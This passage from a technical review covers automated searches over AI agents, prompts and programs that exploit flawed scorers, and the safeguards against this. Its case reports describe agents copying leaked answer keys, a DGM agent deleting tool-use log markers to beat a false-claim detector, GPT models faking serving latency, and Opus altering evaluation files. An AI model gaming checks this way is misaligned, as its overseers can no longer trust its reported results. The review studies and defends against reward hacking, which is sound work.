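Larger search budgets seemed to help. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max both produced better harnesses with 36 hours than with 24, and better still with 48. But each result comes from a single run, and Qwen3.7-Max's improvement from 36 to 48 hours may be ordinary variation between runs. In the main experiment, which used the 48-hour budget, it stopped after 15 rounds and about 200 steps, which the 36-hour budget also allowed.

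Later rounds could also make a harness worse. GLM-5.2's best score so far on the visible tasks, averaged over the run, was 51.0, but its final harness scored 43.5 on the held-out tasks. Lucky scores or harmful late changes can produce such a gap, because Evo-Bench tests the final version even if an earlier one was better.

An overall gain can also hide a large loss on some tasks. When Qwen3.7-Max revised the harness of an agent based on GLM-5.2, the overall score on unseen tasks rose from 38.0 to 42.7, but the score on the 64 general agent tasks fell from 73.4 to 46.9.

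To guard against cheating and overfitting, Huang and colleagues gave the models that made the changes no access to the held-out tasks, fixed the software in which those models worked, and ran the agent in a separate sandbox. These controls make it hard to tailor a harness to the held-out tasks, but they don't make it hard to exploit the language model that judged answers in both sets of tasks.

### Separate scores for the inner and outer loops

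Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, also measured exploitation before and after a search. Their system AIDE², from the company Weco AI, rewrites the code of a research agent in repeated rounds. The agent writes and improves programs for tasks such as training a machine-learning model. The language model inside the agent stays fixed.

1. In the inner loop, the research agent works on each task within a fixed budget. It sees a public score for every program it tries, and submits one program at the end.
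2. The system scores the submitted programs on private data that the research agent never sees. The average private score over all tasks is the agent's grade.
3. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, then rewrites the best version so far.
4. The rewrite becomes the new best version if its grade is higher.

The separation matters because a research agent can raise its public score by fitting the public data too closely. A rewrite that encourages this gains nothing in the outer loop unless the private scores also rise. Over three runs, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that the system rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public score, so an outer loop that used that score would have accepted them. The separation doesn't protect against a flaw that both scores share.

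The main run lasted eight days and produced 100 versions, including the first. The system accepted seven rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. In two other runs, it accepted two and four rewrites. The outer loop selected rewrites by their private grade, so that grade is probably inflated. The final agent also included a patch for one task's scoring script, which had crashed on every test case whenever one failed. The repair was sensible, but it could raise the grade without making the agent better at research.

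Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four benchmarks that had no influence on the search. ALE-Bench consists of programming contests, and MLE-Bench consists of machine-learning competitions. Agents modify research code in FML-Bench and improve a physical weather model in the task based on WeatherBench 2. Higher scores are better.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | After step 47 | After step 85 | Human-built agent |
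|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| WeatherBench 2 | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent beat the starting one by more than 2.5 standard errors on every benchmark, although the weather result comes from one task and three runs. Within each benchmark, all agents had the same limit on cost or steps, so a larger budget doesn't explain the gains. The two rewrites accepted after step 47 made a clear difference only on ALE-Bench, and part of the later rise in the grade may have been luck.

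General changes could again improve the starting agent a lot. It repeated its full history in most prompts, and some of its runs ended early because the prompt no longer fit into the model's context. The final agent used a short summary instead, which made prompts up to 50 times smaller by the end of a run. It also alternated between several strategies, whereas the starting agent always refined its best program. Neither change depends on the details of a particular task, and the search selected both using three different kinds of task.

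For the exploitation test, the agents wrote kernels, small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a graphics processor. The search had included no kernel-writing tasks. The agents saw how fast each kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then inserted the kernels into programs that train three kinds of model, which gave 38 pairs of kernel and training program. A pair counted as exploitation if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but either crashed during training or kept less than half of its speedup there. The exploitation rate was 55% for the starting agent, 39% for the agent after step 47, 32% for the final agent and 39% for the human-built agent.

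An outer search can therefore raise an agent's performance while exploitation falls. This fits the theoretical case in which the outer search selects on a different score from the one the agent exploits. But the evidence is weak. The drop from 55% to 32% is a difference of nine pairs. It would be about twice its standard error if the pairs were independent, but pairs that share a kernel or a training program are not independent. The three agents also come from a single lineage, so another run of the search might have produced a different trend.

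The measure is limited because it includes honest kernels that happen to work poorly in training and leaves out kernels that achieve no speedup even in isolation, so an agent could lower its rate by producing fewer fast kernels.

The final agent also adds a reminder to each request for code, telling the model that a private score will decide the result and that it should prefer solutions that generalize. This reminder may account for much of the drop, although the effect of a similar warning varied widely between models in experiments by Prasad and colleagues. Srikanth and colleagues did not identify which rewrites reduced exploitation. They also ran no comparison search that graded agents on public scores, so they can't show that separating the two scores caused the drop.

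### Searching for a cheaper environment

In ENVOPT, Li and colleagues use a model to reorganize the information that an agent works with, for example by adding an index of files. They aim to cut the agent's running cost without lowering its pass rate. The model that makes the changes receives no grades for its training tasks.

1. The researchers divide the training tasks into separate batches, and measure the agent's cost and pass rate on a validation set.
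2. A research agent receives the current environment, one batch of tasks without graders or answers, and a spending limit.
3. It runs the target agent on the batch, studies what happened and edits the environment. It keeps an edit if the cost falls and the answers still seem as good.
4. ENVOPT measures the cost and pass rate again on the validation set, this time with real graders.
5. If the cost has risen, or the pass rate has fallen by more than a set tolerance, ENVOPT stops and returns the previous environment. Otherwise it continues with the next batch.

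Hiding the reference answers keeps the research agent from copying them into the environment. Using a new batch at each step makes edits that suit only a few tasks less likely to be kept.

The next table gives results on separate test tasks. AutomationBench covers office work across apps such as Gmail and Salesforce, Workspace-Bench covers work with an employee's files, and Data-Eng-Bench covers data engineering. ENVOPT optimized each environment for the model marked as the target, and the researchers then tested other models in the same environment.

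| Benchmark | Model | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Claude Haiku 4.5 (target) | 2.3% | 16.7% | −73% |
| AutomationBench | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.5% | 33.3% | −77% |
| AutomationBench | Claude Opus 5 | 33.8% | 35.2% | −68% |
| Workspace-Bench | GPT-5.4-mini (target) | 39.8% | 43.1% | −48% |
| Workspace-Bench | Claude Opus 5 | 62.3% | 61.1% | −56% |
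| Data-Eng-Bench | GPT-5.6-luna (target) | 50.7% | 53.9% | −53% |
| Data-Eng-Bench | Claude Opus 5 | 63.5% | 63.0% | −50% |

The savings are large and consistent, even for models much stronger than the target. Most came from shorter tool results, since the agents no longer had to search through so much raw data. The pass rates are less conclusive. Haiku 4.5 clearly improved on the 200 test tasks of AutomationBench, but the other two benchmarks had only 80 and 73, too few to distinguish such small changes from noise. The whole AutomationBench search cost about $150.

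The test tasks were new, but they involved the same apps, files or databases as the training tasks, so a file index or a list of useful commands still helped. This kind of transfer is easier than in Harmony Harness, where the agent had to repair types of bug that did not appear during the search. It is also the kind a company needs if its agent always works in the same environment.

Some edits still failed on new tasks. On bug-fixing tasks for Bleve, a text search library, the research agent added a check that failed any solution containing a particular piece of code. The check saved time on the second batch of tasks, but on the third it rejected some correct fixes, and the target agent spent much longer getting around it. The problem appeared during the search because the third batch contained different tasks.

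Withholding the graders created another problem. On Workspace-Bench, the research agent sometimes scored answers itself, using their length or whether they contained certain keywords, and the edits it chose this way often hurt performance on unseen tasks. Li and colleagues changed the agent's instructions after they saw the validation results.

On Data-Eng-Bench, the first step introduced a tool that split database commands at every semicolon, even inside quoted text. The target agent could not tell that the tool had corrupted its commands, so it assumed its own work was wrong and used tokens redoing it. The bug raised costs through four steps before the search found it. ENVOPT's validation check compares each environment's total cost only with the previous environment's, so savings from other edits in the first step could hide the cost of the bug, and later environments inherited the bug.

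## Case reports of searches that exploited their scorer

Held-out tests can't reveal an exploit if their scorer has the same flaw, so researchers usually find exploits by reading the winning prompt or program. The cases they published in 2025 and 2026 involve flaws in a language-model judge, requirements missing from the score, and faults in test code. The cases also differ in whether the exploit came from the outer search, the trained agent, or both.

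### A judge that rewarded vocabulary

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes automatic prompt searches for agents that review contracts. In the compliance tests, the agent decided whether a clause broke a policy, marked the offending text and explained its decision. A language-model judge then compared the explanation with a human reviewer's. An optimizer model rewrote the agent's prompt, and the search kept rewrites that did not lower the pass rate.

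The judge gave heavy weight to certain standard terms, and the optimizer exploited this by rewriting the prompt so that the agent opened every explanation with a fixed passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects did not change. Wahi doesn't explain how the problem was discovered, but comparing those two measures would have revealed it.

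The judge had probably also made the starting score too low. In one case, the agent and the human reviewer both flagged the same clause as invalid, but the judge failed the agent because its explanation lacked a standard phrase. Some of the new passes may therefore have been deserved, though the fixed passage produced them without improving the agent's reasoning. No compliance suite had more than 19 cases, so 23.1% can only mean 3 out of 13, while 80.0% requires a number of cases divisible by five. If both rates come from one suite, they were measured on different sets of cases.

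Here the outer search exploited the flaw. The agent's weights stayed fixed, and it only followed its new instructions. In Wahi's system, one model diagnoses the failed cases using the judge's verdicts and passes the diagnosis to the optimizer, which could have learned the judge's preferences that way. A held-out test with the same judge would probably have shown a similar gain, since the passage works on any contract.

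### Compression programs that compressed nothing

While a language model reads a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in a KV cache, which can take up as much memory as the model itself. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) searched for programs that decide which entries to discard. It used OpenEvolve, an open-source system in which a language model edits code and the search keeps high-scoring versions. Each program's score was the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on RULER, a test of long-context tasks, after the program had compressed the cache. This outer search changed the serving code around the model and kept the model's weights fixed.

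In one experiment, the researchers ran four searches of 500 rounds each and tested the winning programs with instructions to discard 88% of the tokens. Two of the programs scored 95.6, while the model scored 95.7 without compression. The researchers found this suspiciously close, checked which tokens the two programs kept, and found that they had kept them all. In both programs, an edit had removed the step that cuts the ranked list of tokens to the permitted number. The evaluator checked the answers but not how many tokens the program had kept.

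With that step restored, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, compared with 84.6 for the project's best compression program. The low scores are to be expected, because once a program keeps everything, its ranking of tokens no longer affects the answers, so the search can't select for good rankings.

A later search of 1,500 rounds failed in a similar way. By round 1,073 it had found a program that actually compressed the store and scored 90.7 at 83% compression, close to the project's best result of about 91.2. By round 1,264 the lead had passed to a program that scored about 96 by keeping every token. This time the edit was in a part of the code that comments marked as off limits. OpenEvolve did not enforce the marking, and its standard instructions to the editing model did not mention it. A working program had little chance of regaining the lead, because compression rarely makes answers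 more accurate.

Only the outer search exploited this flaw. Llama just answered questions with its full memory available. The model editing the code may have made a programming mistake, which the search kept because it raised the score. Poudel and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of a requirement that a program keep no more tokens than its budget allows.

*Vulcan* (2025) reports a related omission in a search for programs that manage a data cache. A language model wrote fifty programs, some of which appeared to do 3 to 5.1% better than a simple rule that discards the oldest item first. Part of the gain came from understating how much memory the programs used for their own records. Manual inspection found this problem in all fifty, so selection can't explain why the winners had it, although selection may have favored programs that gained more from it.

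### Faster measurements without faster serving

In *InferenceBench* (2026), the trained agent performs the outer search. It has one graphics processor and two hours to build the fastest server it can for a different language model, whose weights are fixed. Its score is the speedup over a basic server, and it counts only if the new server gets at least 95% as many correct answers as the basic one on 500 multiple-choice questions. Another language-model agent then inspects the code, logs and results for cheating.

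One server, built by GPT-5.3 Codex, had a reported speed of 118 million tokens per second. It appeared to take 6.4 nanoseconds per token, while the basic server took 41 milliseconds, about six million times as long. The new server answered 122 questions correctly, just above the threshold of 121.6, which was based on the basic server's 128 correct answers. The inspecting agent flagged the run because the speed was physically implausible and the code interfered with the measurement.

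The narrow pass doesn't show that the agent aimed for the threshold. The final questions came from a different random draw than the ones it could use during development, and chance could easily move the result by ten answers. Random guessing among ten options would get only about 50 right, so the server must have used a working model or stored answers for at least some questions.

In two other runs, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.2 independently found a subtler trick. Their task was to shorten the delay before the first token of an answer. Both servers signaled the start of the answer before the model began processing the prompt. The measured delay fell below 3 milliseconds, compared with 840 milliseconds for the basic server. The answers could still be genuine, so checking their quality would not reveal the trick.

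The test code in these runs trusted timing signals that the server controlled. The trained agent wrote code to exploit this, and GPT-5.2 named the trick in a comment in its server. The agents probably did not find the exploit by blind trial and error, since 92% of all runs tried at most one customized configuration of vLLM, the serving engine that nearly all agents chose. An ordinary parameter search given the same two hours achieved an average speedup of 11.5, compared with 8.1 for the best agent. The parameter search could only choose among documented options, so it could not write a server that faked its timing.

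The inspecting agent flagged 11 of 180 runs. When the researchers checked 50 runs by hand, they found one violation it had missed and no false alarms. When they gave the tested agents a shorter prompt without the list of suggested optimizations, the inspecting agent flagged two of GPT-5.4's 12 runs and six of Claude Opus 4.7's. In many of these runs, the tested agent had passed off a ready-made compressed copy of the model as the original. The standard prompt bans different architectures and smaller distilled models but doesn't mention such copies, so those flags are debatable. In two runs, however, Opus had altered the evaluation files or the requests used for measurement. Whether the same trained agent exploits its scorer can thus depend on its prompt.

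More time may also increase exploitation. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, the average speedup peaked at two hours and had fallen slightly by eight hours. *InferenceBench* attributes this partly to more failed or invalid servers, including some that the inspection flagged, but does not report how many were flagged.

### Other faults in test code

Wahi describes three more cases in which a fault in test code affected a search, each in a different way. In one, the search was tuning a judge that rates code from 1 to 5. The optimizer replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder, and the judge's output no longer contained ratings. The test code silently entered a 3 for each missing rating. Since 3 was closer to the average human rating than the judge's earlier scores were, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the search promoted the broken prompt. Wahi writes that only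 a human audit caught this, although a later table lists the same incident among automatic rejections. The outer search exploited the fault, though probably neither model had any information about it.

In another case, a program that imported human reviews mislabeled some violations as acceptable. When the agent correctly reported missing tax clauses, the judge followed the faulty label and marked the report as an error. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised agreement with the labels but made the agent worse at its job by removing a check it had been doing correctly.

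In the remaining case, the trained agents exploited the fault without a search. Some agents with access to files found saved results that contained the reference answers, and copied them. They scored 100% on a suite of 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% without that access. The copying was discovered because one reference answer was written incorrectly. It treated a harmless period as a fatal violation, which no honest reading of the contract would produce, yet the agents had passed that case too.

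The search and the trained model can also both contribute to an exploit. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), which introduced the self-rewriting DGM agents, reports a run meant to stop an agent from making false claims about using tools. A detector relied on markers that the agent logged when it used a tool. After two rewrites, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers from the log, despite instructions not to change them, and it could still make false claims. The trained model wrote the change, and the search's score rewarded it. Such exploits were more common when the agent could read the detector's code.

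### Writing a shortcut and selecting it

When a language model writes the candidates, an exploit in the winner may come from the model's tendencies, from selection, or from both. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) studied this kind of search with three language models that wrote programs for a graphics processor. In each round, a model revised the current program, and the search kept the revision if it ran faster on a few test configurations, such as particular problem sizes. The task descriptions required programs to work for other configurations too, but the search score didn't include any of them.

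Many winning programs contained special code for the tested configurations. One written by Claude Opus 4.7 ran 8.1 times as fast as the starting program on those configurations, but only 90% as fast on a new one. In its notes, the model called the situation it had optimized for "the benchmark case".

Selection pressure may not be the only cause of the shortcuts. Gallego attributes them to selection alone because nobody had told the models to exploit the test, but that doesn't rule out a tendency to write such code whenever the models know what the test covers. Gallego's audit can't separate the two influences because it covers only the winning programs. Researchers could separate them by counting shortcuts among all the programs a model proposes, and again among the winners. A higher rate among the winners would show that selection contributed.

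### From single cases to rates

Researchers can report only the exploits they notice. They are likely to inspect an impossible speed, or a perfect score like the one Yu and colleagues obtained for insecure code. But if a compression program had kept a fifth of the tokens instead of an eighth, its higher score might have passed for ordinary progress. Published cases therefore probably overrepresent conspicuous exploits, and their number doesn't reliably show how common exploitation is. Wahi likewise warns against inferring frequencies from the failures in his catalog, most of which come from single runs on small test suites with one family of models.

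*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) calls exploitation of the scorer a frequent failure pattern in experiments with AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models evolve programs. One user found that a program had redefined "length". Exploits commonly emerged even after another model had reviewed the experiment's design for loopholes.

Estimating how often searches exploit their scorer requires checking every winner, including those that don't look suspicious. Gallego checked the winners of 65 searches. In 53 of them, the winner was at least 5% faster than the starting program on the tested configurations. On a new configuration, 16 of those 53 (30%) failed to reach a 5% gain or gave wrong results. Nine of the 16 had optimized specifically for the tested configurations, two gave wrong results on untested ones, and three used a strategy that suited only the test data. The other two were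 sound programs that had reached the hardware's speed limit. Four more winners passed with code written for the new configuration, which the task descriptions had accidentally revealed. These rates come from one type of chip and one search per combination of task and model, so they may not apply to prompts or harnesses.

None of these cases compares an agent before and after training on the score that the search used, so they can't show whether earlier training made the exploitation worse. In the compression case, the agent's behavior played no part in the exploitation. *SpecBench* (2026) provides some evidence on search length by tracking a measure of reward hacking as coding agents revised their programs. With two search methods, AIDE and Linear, typical exploitation increased after longer searches. With Autoresearch, which keeps the best version so far, it stayed flatter but did not disappear.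 The most severe cases often became worse as the search continued.

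## Safeguards against exploiting the flaw

Fresh test data corrects for luck but not for a flawed scoring rule, which produces the same error on every new sample. SIREN, the reusable holdout and a final check on new items therefore can't detect exploitation of the flaw. A developer needs a second evaluator as well as new inputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that new inputs can show that a prompt has memorized its test cases, while a second evaluator can show that the prompt exploits the first one.

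### Searching with a different score

As shown earlier, a search that selects on another score Q gives the winner a lead of κ_K·Cov(X, Q)/sd(Q) in X, the exploitation of the training score. If Q is the true value V plus its own error, this lead depends on how strongly that error correlates with X. The table assumes 16 candidates and no noise. V has a spread of 2 points, while X and Q's error each have a spread of 3 points and are unrelated to V.

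| Score used in the search | Gain in true value | Added exploitation of the training score |
|---|---|---|
| Training score again | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Second score, errors correlated at 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Second score, independent errors | 2.0 | 0 |
| Average of both, independent errors | 2.4 | 2.7 |

Searching with an independent second score avoids further exploiting the training score's flaw, although the search will exploit the second score's own flaw by 4.4 points. Averaging the two scores gives the largest gain in true value because their errors partly cancel, but it lets the search exploit the training score's flaw again. If a company suspects that more exploitation of that flaw would start to harm customers, it should search with the second score alone.

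The second score therefore has to overrate different behaviors from the first, which rules out a language-model grader that overrates confident promises as much as customers do. Payment records have errors too, since they count a refund to someone who wasn't entitled to one, but they don't give credit for empty promises. Before the search, a developer can check for shared errors by collecting chats that customers are known to overrate and seeing whether the second score overrates them too.

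The main drawback is delay, because a refund may take weeks while a rating takes seconds. The direct evidence is also limited. Exploitation fell in the AIDE² search, which graded agents on private scores, but no comparison search used public scores.

Repairing the existing score is another option, but it can be difficult. Wahi spent six rounds trying to improve a language-model judge of code quality. Four rounds of changes to its scoring guide never raised its exact agreement with the reference ratings above the original 46.3%. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement to 51.9%. This improvement is uncertain because it reflects only three more matches out of 54 (28 instead of 25), and a model had supplied 39 of the 54 reference ratings.

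### Hiding the grader

Wahi's system, PROCTOR, limits what its models can read to keep them from copying the answer key. A single coordinating agent runs the tests and edits the files. Three other models diagnose failures, write changes to the prompt and review those changes. They have no tools and see only the training cases that the coordinator sends them. The coordinator sees the overall pass rate on the held-out cases but no details of the failures.

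Before Wahi isolated the agents under test, those that found saved answers scored 100% on six test suites. Clean runs on the same suites scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. In a later search with hidden test cases, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. Wahi considers this good evidence of a real improvement, but the held-out gain amounts to only two cases.

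Isolation has side effects. Some agents got stuck in loops because their prompts still included instructions to use tools they no longer had, and Wahi had to add an overriding instruction at the top of the prompts. Hiding the grader also removes feedback that GEPA relies on to write better prompts. When ENVOPT withheld its graders, the research agent sometimes invented its own crude ones.

A search can select an exploit from scores alone, so hiding the grader's text doesn't prevent this. For example, the cache programs that kept every token may have begun as programming mistakes that scored well. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* adds that even a single overall pass rate leaks information if developers repeatedly use it to decide when to stop. They should therefore keep one final test set that they haven't used for any decision.

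### Limiting how far the search goes

The simplest limit is a cap on the number of candidates. In the Gaussian model with independent errors, reducing the search from 256 candidates to 16 lowers the winner's exploitation by nearly 40%, but also lowers the gain in true value by the same proportion. A cap is more useful against rare loopholes, which a small search is unlikely to find.

Stopping early requires a signal other than the one the search optimizes. Ratings may keep rising long after the number of problems the agent solves has levelled off, so a plateau in the ratings comes too late. The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues instead requires a limit on how far the proxy can differ from the true reward, which they suggest estimating from a sample of expert judgments. The rule can give up much of the attainable reward, though it lost less when the proxy was accurate.

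A search can also stay close to a known default. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives a guarantee for this. Let d be the KL divergence between the agent's new and old behavior, and suppose that the exploitation in any single output lies within a range of width M. Average exploitation can then rise by at most

M·√(d/2).

The proof has two steps. First, the average of a bounded quantity can change by at most M times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Second, Pinsker's inequality limits this distance to at most √(d/2).

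For ratings from one to five stars, the exploitation in a chat can range from −4 to +4, so M is 8. To guarantee that exploitation rises by no more than 0.1 stars, d must be at most 0.0003, which would leave the search almost no room to change the agent. A limit on prompt edits is easier to apply but offers no such guarantee, because a single sentence can change how the agent handles every refund. PROCTOR allows at most two edited instructions and one new example per round, but these edits can add up to a large change over many rounds.

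Staying near the default also fails if the default already exploits the flaw. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* illustrates this with five possible outputs. The most common one is worthless but scores 0.9 out of 1 on the proxy. Adjusting the probabilities, even within tight limits, lowered the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.04. Similarly, an agent that learned in training to make false promises already exploits the flaw by default.

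### Quantilizers

A search can also choose at random among several good candidates instead of always taking the best one. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, analyzed agents that choose this way and called them quantilizers. A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution γ, such as the actions a person would be likely to take, ranks these actions by expected score, and draws one at random from the top fraction q (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

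Suppose each action a has a hidden cost c(a) that is never negative. Taylor's bound on the expected cost follows in three steps.

1. The top fraction has a total probability of q under γ, and the quantilizer gives every other action a probability of zero.
2. The probabilities within the top fraction must now add up to one, so each of them grows by a factor of 1/q. No action's probability can therefore exceed γ(a)/q.
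3. Multiplying by the costs and adding up gives an expected cost of at most (1/q)·Σ γ(a)·c(a), which is 1/q times the expected cost under γ.

Drawing from the top 10% therefore causes at most ten times as much expected harm as drawing from γ, and drawing from the top 1% at most a hundred times as much. These limits hold even if the most harmful actions score highest.

Suppose the company's engineers write 40 prompts independently in their usual way, and such prompts lead to a false promise in 0.5% of chats on average. If the company picks one of the four top-rated prompts at random, the expected rate is at most 5%, compared with at most 20% if it always picks the top-rated prompt. When the flaw is mild, as in the Gaussian example with independent errors, the random choice lowers the gain in true value from 2.4 points to 1.9.

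Best-of-n sampling has a similar bound, since it makes no output more than n times as likely. Taking the best of ten outputs has the same worst case as a quantilizer that draws from the top 10%. But the best of ten is at the 91st percentile on average, compared with the 95th for the quantilizer. According to MIRI, Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better than the quantilizer.

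The guarantee depends entirely on γ. If the trained agent makes false promises in 20% of chats under ordinary prompts, a tenfold limit allows them in every chat. The bound also doesn't cover prompts that GEPA writes by revising earlier high-scoring prompts, because they no longer come from the trusted distribution. MIRI notes that quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. Repeated searches have a related problem, because taking the top tenth of the previous round's top tenth raises the limit to a hundredfold.

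### Tuning the strength of selection

A developer who can obtain some true scores can use them to calculate how strongly to select. HedgeTune, by Khalaf and colleagues, does this for best-of-n sampling.

1. The developer collects outputs from the model without any selection, and scores each with both the proxy and a more trustworthy measure.
2. HedgeTune converts each proxy score to a rank u between 0 and 1, which gives an estimate of r(u), the average true reward at each rank.
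3. It then finds the n at which further samples stop helping, by solving

∫₀¹ r(u)·(1 + n·ln u)·uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

4. It rounds n to a whole number.

The left side is the rate at which the average true reward changes with n. For example, let r(u) = u − u¹⁰⁰. True reward then rises with the proxy up to about the 95th percentile and falls to zero at the top. The average true reward under best-of-n is n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 100), which peaks at 0.82 when n = 10. It is 0.49 at both n = 1 and n = 100.

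Khalaf and colleagues tested the approach with small learned reward models and found settings that reached the peak true reward. When the proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, the best setting was no selection. They had true scores for about ten million responses, far more than most developers could collect.

HedgeTune also assumes that the true reward has only one turning point. A rare loophole can violate this assumption, so a developer should look at the whole estimated curve. For a prompt search, each true score would require hundreds of chats, and a company with enough true scores could choose the best prompt directly. A tuned limit is worthwhile mainly if the company can reuse it in many later searches. The company would have to recalculate the limit after retraining the agent or changing how it drafts prompts.

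### Using several evaluators

A candidate that exploits a flaw in one evaluator may not score well on another, so a search can average several evaluators' scores, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty when they disagree. *From Curiosity to Caution* takes a similarly pessimistic approach with a single reward model, subtracting a penalty for responses whose scores are uncertain. Pessimistic scoring may lead the search to reject good candidates simply because they are unusual.

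Averaging cancels only the errors that evaluators don't share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula for J evaluators whose errors have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is

σ²·(1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J).

This equals the variance from J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent evaluators. With a correlation of 0.5, four evaluators reduce variance as much as 1.6 independent ones would, and adding more can never do better than two independent ones. In a test with real reward models, a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent evaluators.

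Afrin and Shihab also bound the effect of selection. For light-tailed errors, the winner's score overstates its quality by at most √(2v·ln K) on average, apart from any bias common to all candidates. K is the number of candidates, and v limits the spread of the panel's average error and equals its variance if the errors are normal. Halving v lowers this bound as much as cutting the search from 256 candidates to 16.

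Agreement among the evaluators doesn't show that they are right. If they all add the same bonus for a confident tone, their scores look the same as if a confident tone made the answers better. Afrin and Shihab use this argument to prove that no analysis of the scores alone can detect a shared error. A developer needs an outside measure, such as payment records, to detect one.

In one of their experiments, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 math problems, and a panel of five evaluators chose the answer with the highest average score for each problem. At least one answer was correct for 37% of the problems, but the panel chose a correct answer for only 10%. The panel overstated quality much less than single evaluators did and chose correctly 2.8 percentage points more often. None of the five other ways of combining the scores, including taking the lowest score and penalizing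 disagreement, clearly led to better choices than the plain average.

In training experiments, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that groups of reward models reduced exploitation, though some exploits survived because every member made similar mistakes. Groups worked better if their members had started from different random seeds in pretraining, the initial training on general text, than if they differed only in later fine-tuning. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains theoretically why such groups help. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained against several evaluators at first became more accurate at math, but later its accuracy fell while the group's score kept rising.

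### Safety as a separate objective

A search that optimizes one overall score can trade safety for a gain elsewhere. A common remedy is a hard threshold, which rejects any candidate below a minimum safety score. Yu and colleagues compared this with several other rules in their search for harnesses that write secure code. The table shows the percentage of the 30 search tasks with functional code and with secure code.

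| Rule for accepting a harness | Functional | Secure |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 66.7% | 56.7% |
| Hard threshold | 70.0% | 60.0% |
| Weighted sum of both goals | 70.0% | 73.3% |
| One goal per round, in turn | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| Separate objectives, largest weighted shortfall | 76.7% | 93.3% |

A threshold treats all candidates above it alike, so the search doesn't reward further improvements in safety. Under the last rule, Harmony Harness's own, the search keeps optimizing security as long as security lags behind.

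These scores come from the tasks used in the search, and the Harmony Harness gains were smaller on new tasks. A stricter threshold might have done better. But the results with the threshold and with separate objectives differ by ten tasks out of 30, which is large enough to take seriously.

A threshold is still useful as a final veto on outcomes that no rating can justify, such as revealing another customer's address. Neither approach protects against a flaw in the safety measure. The search also requires an additional measurement for every candidate and a decision about how much each goal matters.

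### Fixed checks and unpassable cases

Prompts are easy to read, so a person can often find and delete an instruction that exploits the score, as Biddulph and Carroll did with a language model's help. PROCTOR inspects each proposed change in three stages.

1. A program checks the number of edited instructions and new examples. It also searches for phrases that tell the agent to read files or run commands, and confirms that the changed prompt still produces output in the required format.
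2. A language model reviews the text, looking for rules that merely memorize a test case.
3. The coordinator applies the change and runs the training cases again. It restores the old prompt if the pass rate falls and the optimizer can't repair the change.

The language model can't overrule the program. This matters because the optimizer gets up to three attempts to pass review and sees the reviewer's objections each time, so it may learn to satisfy the reviewer instead of improving the prompt.

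Over about 50 rounds of search, Wahi recorded 13 changes that were rejected or reversed. Six had the reviewer's approval but lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Three told the agent to read files or run commands. Two broke the limit on examples, but only because the optimizer's instructions allowed three examples and the program allowed one.

The inspections use few tokens compared with the tests. In one search with 100 cases, the models that diagnosed failures, wrote the change and reviewed it used about 15,000 tokens in total, while running the tests used about 45 million. But fixed checks find only the problems their author anticipated. For example, PROCTOR has no check for stock phrases that raise a judge's scores, and those phrases would still score well if the tests were rerun with the same judge.

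An unpassable case is a test whose answer key contains something no honest agent could produce. Wahi got the idea from the accidental case that treated a harmless period as a fatal violation. The company could write a test chat for the support agent in which a reply counts as correct only if it contains a confirmation number found only in the answer key. If an agent passes, it has probably read the key, even if nobody knows how. Adding one such case to each test suite takes almost no work.

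A pass should prompt an investigation, but it doesn't prove that the agent copied the answer, because a bug in the grader could also cause a pass. A failure is only weak evidence that the agent isn't copying, since it may copy some answers and not others. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* also recommends leaving these cases out of the main score, because otherwise the search will favor agents that pass them. The cases can reveal leaked answers, but they can't reveal a flaw in how customers rate chats.

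### A worked procedure

Suppose the support company trained its agent on star ratings and now wants a better prompt. It could combine these safeguards as follows.

1. **Define the goal and the flaw.** The company wants solved problems. It counts a problem as solved if any refund owed has arrived and the customer hasn't written again within 14 days. A false promise is a chat in which the agent promises a refund that the payment records don't show.
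2. **Measure the trained agent before searching.** The company records ratings, solved problems and false promises under the current prompt and a few alternatives. If it still has the model from before training, it tests that too, which shows how much exploitation comes from training.
3. **Choose a search score.** It ranks prompts by the share of problems solved and leaves ratings out. Customers who give up also stop writing, so a person reads a random sample of "solved" chats to see how often this happens.
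4. **Separate the data.** It sets aside one group of chats for the final test. The model that writes prompts sees neither those chats nor the code that scores them. Offline tests include one unpassable case.
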